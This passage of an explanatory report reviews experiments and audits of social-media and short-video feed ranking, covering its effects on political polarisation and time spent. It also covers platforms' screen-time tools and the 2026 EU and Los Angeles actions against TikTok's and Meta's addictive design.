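Switching on the ranked feed changed people's opinions. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% against 33%). An index of all the policy questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, mostly because of Republicans and independents. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off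 left the index almost unchanged.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several ways of re-ordering feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Two had statistically significant effects on their own. One promoted "bridging" posts, which appeal across political lines, and demoted toxic ones, while the other added news.

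| Experiment | What changed | People | Time | Effect on dislike of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one, Facebook and Instagram | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, X | 727 | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added, X | 529 | 1 week | 2.48 degrees colder |
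| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |

### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different things. A chronological feed changes the whole feed at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political content, and the effects of these two changes may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91% of the hostile posts, far more than an ordinary ranking change would, and left the rest of the feed alone.

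Suppose that switching from a ranked to a chronological feed removes 20% of hostile posts. If removing 91% warms people's feelings by 2.11 degrees and the effect is proportional, removing 20% would warm them by roughly half a degree. Researchers using the same methods would need about 27,000 participants to detect so small a change reliably, far more than took part in either experiment on X. Engagement ranking could therefore make people slightly more hostile without any of these experiments detecting it.

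The effect may not be proportional to the change in exposure. Adding hostile posts increased people's exposure by only 23% but cooled their feelings by about as much as removing 91% of such posts warmed them. But both estimates are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for removing posts and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for adding them. Removal could still have had four times the effect, which would be roughly proportional.

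The platforms also differed, and people go to X for politics more than to most others. Hostile political posts made up almost 11% of what Piccardi's participants normally saw there, and the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics, so removing the same proportion of hostile posts on another platform would usually remove fewer posts.

Waiting longer to survey people could make the measured effect larger or smaller. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a one-week change, when a small shift in feeling might not yet have faded. The other teams waited weeks or months, which gives an effect time to build up but also gives people time to get used to the new feed. An experiment that removed hostile posts for three months and surveyed people every week could show whether the effect grows or fades.

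Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for why switching a ranking off has so little effect. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows those accounts and keeps seeing their posts. If this explanation is right, the Facebook and Instagram study may have removed the ranking after it had already had its effect.

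This explanation fits the data, but only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed. These users had deliberately turned off X's default, so they may react to ranked posts differently than people who never did. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a wish to control one's own feed.

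### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook temporarily changed its ranking during the 2020 study, introducing "break glass" measures around the election to limit misleading and inflammatory posts. In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had left the ranked feed unusually free of misinformation, so readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from untrustworthy news.

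The measures don't undermine the random assignment, since everyone in the control group had the feed that Facebook was running at the time. But they do affect how to interpret the result. If the emergency feed was also less hostile than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate the effect of Facebook's normal ranking on affective polarisation.

The later experiment on X makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Gauthier and colleagues ran it outside an election and without the company's involvement, and they also found that switching the ranking off had no effect on affective polarisation. They acknowledge that X could have changed its ranking during the study without their knowledge. In Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023), Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers on the Facebook and Instagram study, gave a simpler explanation for that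 study's result, saying that social media is only one of many influences on people's politics.

### Experiments with video

The largest set of experiments on video recommendations found very little effect on opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered some people three recommendations from the same political side and one from the other, and everyone else two from each. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

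The slanted recommendations hardly ever changed people's policy views. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The recommendations didn't consistently change affective polarisation either.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched very little. Among people who received them, the share of liberal videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and fell by 12 points for conservatives. Each person chose four videos, so 12 points is about half a video. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a mild slant does little in one sitting, but only weak evidence about the effect of a feed that shows someone the same side's videos every day for a year.

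The fourth experiment came closer to short video, because people watched a fixed sequence and couldn't choose the videos. Liu and colleagues compare it to autoplay or YouTube Shorts. Some sequences on the minimum wage became steadily more extreme, while others stayed at the same level. Whether the videos escalated had no detectable effect on opinions, but which side they took had a modest effect on moderates. The videos weren't Shorts, however, and the site didn't personalise them.

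Slanted recommendations didn't reliably increase watch time either. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when the recommendations were slanted. A platform that aimed only to maximise watch time would therefore slant some people's feeds and balance others'.

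Short-video creators can change people's political opinions over a longer period. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube during the 2024 election campaign, and encouraged some of them to follow particular creators. To get people to watch, the researchers offered some participants nine quizzes worth $20 each that covered only the creators' non-political content. Participants who were offered the quizzes and encouraged to follow progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged, and their policy views moved to the left. Another group received the same encouragement to follow non-political creators, so more time on the apps can't explain the difference.

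This is the closest thing to a field experiment on short-video apps, but it changed whom people followed, not how the apps ranked videos. It also shows persuasion rather than affective polarisation. A young voter who comes to support a higher minimum wage after months of watching a creator hasn't necessarily come to dislike Republicans. In a smaller field experiment at an American public university, watching political influencers on TikTok gave young adults more negative emotions but had no apparent effect on their political attitudes.

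### What TikTok and Shorts recommend

Without experiments on the ranking itself, researchers have mostly used automated accounts to record what the apps show. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, completed 323 week-long runs with such accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia over the 27 weeks before and around the election. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party. They then spent six days watching what the For You feed recommended, about 284,000 videos in all.

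Accounts of both kinds received more videos that agreed with their side as the election approached. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more such videos than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Democratic accounts therefore had healthier feeds by the measure of one-sided exposure, but most of the opposing material consisted of attacks. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, and Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were rare for both.

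Engagement ranking may not be the cause of this skew. Likes, comments, plays and follower counts couldn't explain it, though viewing data that only TikTok can see might. The choice of starting videos may also have mattered, because eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok might recommend different videos to fans of senators than to fans of political entertainers, whichever party they support. The researchers also had transcripts for only about a quarter of the recommendations.

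Ibrahim and colleagues state that they measured exposure, not affective polarisation or changes in attitude. They note that young voters moved 10 points towards Trump between 2020 and 2024, but their audit can't show that TikTok contributed to this shift.

Divisive videos get more engagement on TikTok. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) found this for toxic and partisan content across 51,680 political videos. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. But high totals can be a result of recommendation as well as a cause, since a video will get more likes if the app shows it to more people. In Ibrahim's data, videos attacking a party had more views and likes than videos praising one, but the two kinds got about the same engagement per view, and the supportive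 videos got more comments.

A few viral videos can also produce a misleading average. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which the average pro-Palestinian video had nearly five times as many views as the average pro-Israeli one, although the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer. A researcher who counts every video separately may mistake one account's brief run of popular videos for favouritism by the platform. The audit examined 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts and found no evidence of moderate or large suppression of either side's reach by TikTok. This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who measured what new users see rather than each account's reach.

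*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Hossner, 2026) used accounts that supported or opposed positions on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, and found that TikTok's recommendations amplified polarised views much more on some subjects than on others. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found signs that TikTok sometimes moves comments that agree with a user's politics towards the top without hiding the rest, although that part of the analysis covered only five videos.

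YouTube Shorts seems to lead new viewers away from politics. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) used software to open Shorts about the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's 2024 election in a browser with no history and scroll through 50 recommendations. The first recommendation usually had almost nothing to do with the original subject, and entertainment soon dominated. This happened whether each clip played for three seconds, fifteen seconds or up to a minute.

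Engagement ranking can therefore reduce people's exposure to politics if jokes and music hold their attention better. They might then see less hostility, but also less news. However, each session started from a single political clip, so the result describes what a new user would see. On TikTok, accounts that had watched hundreds of partisan videos kept getting more political content than neutral accounts for the rest of the week. No comparable political audit of Instagram Reels seems to exist, which is a serious gap because Reels now account for much of Instagram's use.

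### What may carry over from posts to video

Most of the causal evidence on ranking and polarisation comes from feeds of posts rather than short video, partly for technical reasons. A browser extension can re-order a website, but people mostly watch short video in phone apps, where *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* could not intervene. Software can also judge written posts more easily than clips, whose hostility may lie in a tone of voice or in music.

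The finding most likely to carry over to short video is that people feel colder towards the other party after a week of seeing more attacks on it. The effect doesn't depend on the attacks being in writing, and TikTok clearly has political attacks to recommend. Seeing and hearing the speaker might make them more powerful. But someone whose feed is mostly recipes and football may see too few political clips for the effect to be noticeable.

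The lasting effect of switching on X's ranking is less likely to work in the same way on TikTok, since it seems to depend on whom people follow. TikTok users see mostly strangers' videos, so the app's record of what they have watched may play the same role as a list of followed accounts. Users can't look through the habits a recommender has inferred the way they can look through the accounts they follow and remove an activist.

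The effect on votes is even less certain. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook. Leaving reduced political polarisation in 2018. During the 2020 election, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. That experiment also found no measurable effect on polarisation. Leaving Facebook also cuts people off from the friends, news and advertisements they see there, so even a clear result wouldn't show that ranking was responsible.

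### What a calmer feed would cost a platform

The experiments suggest that a platform would lose little user attention to its competitors if it showed fewer hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts when they removed almost all hostile posts from people's feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

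For someone who uses Facebook for 30 minutes a day, 0.37 minutes is about 1.2% of that time, more than twice what Kuaishou gained from its new recommender. The engineer's account of Meta relaxing its limits on borderline posts suggests that a platform losing users to a rival might refuse to give up even that much.

The effects could be different if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Creators would then have less reason to make hostile posts, which is partly why *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts a larger reduction in polarisation. Users who enjoy attacks on their opponents might also move to a rival platform that still showed such posts, and an experiment on a few thousand volunteers could not detect this.

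## Time limits and bedtime reminders: platforms restraining their own feeds

If the race view is right, a platform that makes its own feed less gripping should lose users' time to rivals that don't. Companies sometimes say they are holding back, usually by offering reminders, daily limits or fewer notifications. Some have measured the results in experiments that they published or that lawsuits revealed.

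### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

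From 29 April to 6 May, the platform made a random 10% of its users eligible for the campaign. If an eligible user opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed, so each person got at most one boosted reminder. The average user sees about 400 videos a day on the app. The researchers compared 100,000 eligible users with 100,000 others.

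Only 18.5% of the eligible users received a reminder, partly because about a third of the sample never opened the app during those hours. In the comparison group, 2.3% also saw one. Yet the eligible group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the comparison group's that week, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The increase in total use settled at just under 1% and was no longer detectable after the sixth week.

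These averages include the many eligible users who never saw a reminder. For people who saw one only because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. Such a large effect from one short clip is hard to believe. The estimate assumes that eligibility affected people only through the reminder, so it would be too high if the bonus changed their feeds in some other way. The 14.75% figure doesn't depend on that assumption.

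The reminders may have worked as intended on some people. Among users who hadn't opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, those eligible for reminders spent about 2% less time on it at night than those who weren't, though the difference was only marginally significant.

### How one clip could change a feed

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about what its users like. In their explanation, a recommender that shows someone too few celebrity videos collects little evidence that the person would like more, so it leaves the feed as it is. The researchers call this an "inaction zone". The reminders showed these people a celebrity, and their reactions provided the missing evidence.

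In a simplified version of their model, $m_0$ is the system's estimate of how much celebrity content a user wants, $\theta$ is how much they really want, and $\omega$ is the weight the system gives to new evidence. Then

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta, \qquad \text{and the feed changes only if } \omega\,|\theta - m_0| > \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest change worth making. Suppose the system's estimate is 2% of the feed, the user would really like 6%, and $\Delta$ is one percentage point. With everyday evidence and a weight of 0.1, the estimate would move by only 0.4 points, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate moves by two points and the share of celebrity videos doubles to 4%.

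The feeds changed roughly as this theory predicts. Games, anime and sport, which celebrity fans tend to watch, took up more of the eligible users' recommendations, while books, cars and current affairs took up less. The changes lasted after the bonus ended. The short-video recommender doesn't control live streams, and time spent on them didn't change. This counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people like the app more.

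But the changes were tiny. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06% during the campaign, which could hardly keep people up by itself. The researchers suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, since people became more likely to watch its recommendations in almost every category. The theory also predicts the largest changes for people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

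Habit could also explain part of the result. Someone who stays up watching for a week may find it easier to stay up the next week, just as experiment participants paid to cut their social media use kept using it less after the payments stopped. The researchers reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than reshape their feeds. This doesn't fully rule out habit, because the recommender takes the time of day into account. If it shows more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon, people who stay up later will see more of both even if the system has learned nothing new about them.

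The platform could test this by repeating the campaign and keeping reactions to the reminders out of the recommender's training data for half the eligible users. If late-night use rose only in the other half, the explanation would be right, and the platform would also have a way to send reminders without increasing late-night use.

The campaign increased the time people spent on the platform, so we can't use it to measure what a platform loses by restraining its feed. It shows that a company can sincerely try to reduce late-night use and still increase it, and that nobody would have known without a comparison group.

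### TikTok's one-hour limit

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. The limit is a prompt that teenagers can easily bypass or turn off, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. TikTok's own test of the limit became public by accident in October 2024, when Kentucky and other states sued the company. Kentucky had redacted parts of its complaint, but a local radio station could still copy and paste the hidden text.

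*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported the contents of the complaint's hidden passages. In the test, teenagers' average time on TikTok fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. A project manager had written, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok judged the feature by three measures, none of which was time saved. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint also alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%.

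TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and that it had introduced the limit and its other safeguards voluntarily. TikTok's opponent in the lawsuit did choose the quotations, but TikTok's published reply gave no other figure for the minutes saved.

Later evidence comes mostly from experts hired by the plaintiffs in the American lawsuits. Chapman and Steinberg cite internal messages in which TikTok's leadership said it could accept a 5% drop in time spent on the app from screen-time tools for minors and excessive users. For the tenth of teenagers who used the app for more than four hours a day, a 5% drop would be about 12 minutes a day. An employee also warned that advertising revenue could fall if these users spent less time on the app.

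Fear of losing users to Instagram may explain why TikTok set a 5% ceiling on the loss it would accept, but not why it stopped so far below that ceiling. The ceiling itself seems to fit the race view, and a TikTok presentation from 2021 described an "arms race for attention". But 5% is a lot by the industry's standards, about nine times what Kuaishou gained in its main app from its new recommender, and the one-hour prompt caused less than a third of that loss. Kentucky complained in its filing, as quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), that the drop was "far less than the amount TikTok expected and had approved as acceptable". TikTok could therefore have made the prompt harder to dismiss without exceeding the loss it had already agreed to.

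One of the plaintiffs' experts reports a much larger effect, saying that TikTok's screen-time tools reduced minors' use in tests by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Ten minutes is 9% of the 108.5-minute average, which would exceed the 5% ceiling. The two tests may have covered different tools or different groups of teenagers.

Few people use tools they have to switch on themselves. During 2024, adoption of TikTok's daily limit reminder, which was on by default, was between 77% and 91%. Adoption was about 1.5% for screen-time breaks and no more than 1.8% for sleep reminders, although at least a fifth of users had told TikTok they wanted more help managing their time. Meta found a similar gap when it let people hide like counts on posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal document in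 which 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

A default doesn't help much if users can dismiss it. In an undated TikTok study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos suggesting a break. California's one-hour default for personalised feeds, which TikTok is fighting in court, is stricter because only a verified parent can change it (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

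### When holding back pays

A platform can also hold back by leaving out things that people respond to but don't much value. Facebook tried this by sending some users only the notifications it considered relevant. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. The result appears in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities.

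Instagram's experience helps explain why sending fewer notifications might reduce visits so little. Meta (2022) found that when Instagram chose whom to notify by how likely they were to click, it sent many of its daily digests to very active users. Many of those users would have seen the same stories anyway, so the notification interrupted them without bringing Instagram an extra visit.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group with the old ranking. Facebook ran the opposite test, removing some of its quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

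So a platform can sometimes hold back alone and gain from it, contrary to the strongest form of the race view. People in these tests could have opened a rival app whenever they liked, although YouTube's test took place before TikTok reached the United States, when holding back was easier than it would be now. However, the platforms gave up clickbait and unwanted notifications. Giving up infinite scroll or a well-chosen next clip would probably hurt them much more.

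Such reversals also seem to be rare. A review of 200 Netflix experiments found that in 95% of them the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft's researchers couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction. Participants in the workshop thought published reversals give a misleading impression because they make better stories, but named changes to content quality as one area where reversals are more common.

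These reviews probably miss some reversals, though. Teams usually end a test early when the results look very bad, so if a change reduces viewing time for a few weeks but recovers it over a year, the test may never run long enough to show the recovery.

Some improvements to a feed don't require the platform to accept a short-term loss. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender trained partly on users' answers to questionnaires. It raised satisfaction, watch time and retention in a seven-day test. Pinterest trained its recommender to predict which posts people would come back to, and total time rose by 0.39% over two months, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). Any company would want changes like these, so they provide little evidence of whether it would accept a loss.

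### How long a platform has to wait

Suppose 1,000 people each spend 1,000 minutes a month on an app, 5% of them leave every month, and nobody joins. The company makes a change that cuts everyone's time by 2%, to 980 minutes, but reduces monthly departures to 4%. The table gives the results in thousands of minutes.

| Month | Old feed, this month | New feed, this month | Old feed, total so far | New feed, total so far |
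|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 980.0 | 1,000.0 | 980.0 |
| 2 | 950.0 | 940.8 | 1,950.0 | 1,920.8 |
| 3 | 902.5 | 903.2 | 2,852.5 | 2,824.0 |
| 5 | 814.5 | 832.4 | 4,524.4 | 4,523.4 |
| 6 | 773.8 | 799.1 | 5,298.2 | 5,322.4 |
| 12 | 568.8 | 625.5 | 9,192.8 | 9,488.6 |

The new feed brings in more minutes per month from the third month onwards, makes up for its early losses in the sixth, and is 3.2% ahead in total after a year.

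The average user's total minutes on the app equal their monthly minutes divided by the monthly departure rate. The old feed yields 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 minutes and the new one yields 980 / 0.04 = 24,500. A 2% cut in monthly minutes therefore eventually increases total minutes if it reduces the departure rate by more than 2%, here from 5% to below 4.9%. Simionato (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, warns of the reverse case, in which a change looks good at first and neutral later but still loses value because users have left.

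Real departures would probably fall more gradually. Workshop participants said that a change to social media ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If departures in the example fell halfway from 5% to 4% in the first month, and by half the remaining distance in each month after that, the new feed would pull ahead in the fourth month and make up its losses in the seventh.

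Most companies decide much sooner. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less, and Kuaishou judged the ranking change in *SWIM* (2026) after seven days. At that point the new feed in the example would look 2% worse, and it would still be 1% behind at the end of the first quarter. A team with quarterly targets for time spent would therefore have good reason to drop it.

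Rivals can also eliminate a platform's gain from restraining its feed. The minutes that people no longer spend on the app may go to a competitor, whose recommender then has more data about them. If this draws away enough people that departures fall only to 4.9%, the new feed's monthly minutes don't catch up with the old feed's until month 21, and its total minutes never do. Experiments on a small share of users can't detect all of this, because a rival has no reason to respond until the change reaches everyone.

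The incentive disappears for people who come back out of habit. If they keep opening the app however much they regret it, departures stay at 5% and the company loses 2% of its minutes every month without retaining any more users. Teenagers on TikTok may be close to this case. TikTok estimated that 95% of smartphone users under 17 opened the app at least once a month, so a gentler feed could prevent few departures.

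Even when the incentive works, it rewards a company for keeping people on the app longer. After the change, the average user in the example spends 4,500 more minutes there. That may be fine for someone who wanted a better feed, but it doesn't help a teenager who wanted to spend less time on TikTok.

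## Courts and regulators on addictive design

A platform that makes its feed less gripping may lose users to rivals, and it has little to gain from restraint towards teenagers who will keep coming back anyway. The standard remedy for this kind of race is a rule that binds all competitors. In 2026 regulators and courts in Europe and the United States acted against what they call addictive design, features such as infinite scroll and autoplay that they blame for compulsive use. Most of these actions bind only one company, which can make them much less useful than a general rule.

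### Why a rule should cover every platform

In the invented example of the race, platforms A and B both switch to short video and earn 44 each. If a minute of short video is worth 0.8 to users, they get 88 in total instead of 100. If a law then forces only A back to the old format, A's earnings fall to 30 and B's rise to 56. Users now spend 30 minutes on the old format and 70 on short video, for a total value of 30 + 70 × 0.8 = 86, slightly less than the 88 they had without the law. A law that covers only A helps users only if a minute of short video is worth less than 0.75. A law that covers both platforms takes users back to 100.

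A rule that binds both A and B also needs a smaller penalty than one that binds only A. While B offers short video, A loses 14 by going back to the old format, so it will comply only if the penalty is above 14. If the law holds B to the old format too, A gains 6 by breaking the rule, so any penalty above 6 is enough.

Both platforms would welcome the general rule in this example, because each would earn 50 instead of 44. They would oppose it if short video came to earn as much per minute as the old format, since each would then earn 55 without it. They can't easily write the rule themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they offer.

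### The European Union's cases against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies the same duties to every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't ban infinite scroll or any particular way of ranking videos. Article 34 requires companies to assess the risks their services create, including how the design of their recommender systems contributes to them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 35 requires safeguards that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. A company can therefore break the law by failing to assess a risk properly, or by doing too little about a risk it has assessed.

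The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, announced its first preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design on 6 February 2026. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that rewarding users with new content as they scroll could put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design, and Isola told Stokel-Walker that the Commission seemed to consider the app's existing screen-time limits insufficient. TikTok's own test supports that view, since its one-hour prompt cut teenagers' use by only 1.4%.

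After further findings in July about the protection of minors, the European Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it objected to "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in sadness, isolation or body image with more and more videos on the same subject. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

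Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as clips from the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. One clip may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer's well-being. Deleting individual videos can't solve this problem, because nothing is wrong with any single one.

The Commission spent two and a half years building its methods, obtained internal documents, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" of similar videos doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues found the button more effective, although a rejected subject sometimes came back when an account started watching it again. Both findings could be right, because real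 people sometimes watch what they have rejected. Outsiders can't resolve this by repeating the Commission's tests, which it keeps secret so that platforms can't tailor their systems to pass them.

TikTok's published risk assessment offers little evidence in reply. Isola notes that TikTok recognises the danger of "Concentrated Content" but gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates this category's risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It bases the lower rating partly on the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so those removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth clip on the same theme.

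TikTok may have better evidence than this. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A control group of that size could show how far the changes reduced repetition, which is close to what Article 35 requires. But its members went without the protection, and they included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators have demanded answers from TikTok about his death.

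### Ranking by what users ask for

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, and less on signals such as viewing time. It objects that when someone repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

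In the invented ranking example, the gag scored 5.0 and the explainer 4.9. If the platform stopped awarding points for finishing a clip and for seconds watched, the gag would score 1.2 and the explainer 1.6, so the explainer would rank first. But the recommender would lose most of its data, because every viewer produces watch time and few use the controls. Viewer surveys like YouTube's are one way to make up for the lost data.

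Ranking by stated preference helps a user who lingered on a clip without wanting more like it, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Someone with an eating disorder may honestly ask for more weight-loss videos, just as Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study wanted to see attacks on their opponents. For users who do want more, the platform would still have to apply something like dispersion against their wishes.

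### The penalty, and what happens next

If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker applies this percentage to the parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate". None of the findings is a final decision. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence, and Isola pointed to an earlier DSA case in which this stage took a year or more. Officials acknowledged that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes, but they would discuss only TikTok. Until there are similar cases against Instagram and YouTube,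 TikTok could have to weaken its recommender while its closest competitors keep theirs.

A new law could avoid that problem. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could weaken the rule, because a platform might comply by adding a survey question that barely affects its recommendations.

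The proposal would also block accounts for children under 13 and set 15 as the minimum age for opening one. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that children between 13 and 15 could have only a "mini account" created by a parent, with limited contacts and a cap of one hour a day. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

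Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, points out that Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires "appropriate and proportionate" protection for minors, and that the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it in 2025. The guidelines cover recommender systems. A planned Digital Fairness Act may also require platforms to let people of any age turn off autoplay and infinite scroll.

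### The Los Angeles verdict

American law has no equivalent of Articles 34 and 35, so the main cases there have been lawsuits over past harm. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided for K.G.M., the young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for damaging her mental health. It found that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps negligently and had failed to warn of the dangers, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). It awarded her $6 million.

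To find negligence under California law, jurors had to decide that the companies had been careless and that this carelessness was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The carelessness didn't have to be the only cause, so the jury could hold the companies responsible even if it thought that other troubles in her life had also made her ill.

Jurors also saw the internal documents with Meta's targets and milestones for the time users spent on its apps. The documents are good evidence that Meta designed the apps to increase that time. They can't show what made one user ill, so that part of the case depended on evidence about her.

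In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and denied Meta and Google a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta had appealed by 10 July, ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

The $6 million award is small for Meta, which took in that much every 16 minutes in 2025, on revenue of $201 billion. But the case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. At $6 million each, 3,000 successful claims would cost $18 billion.

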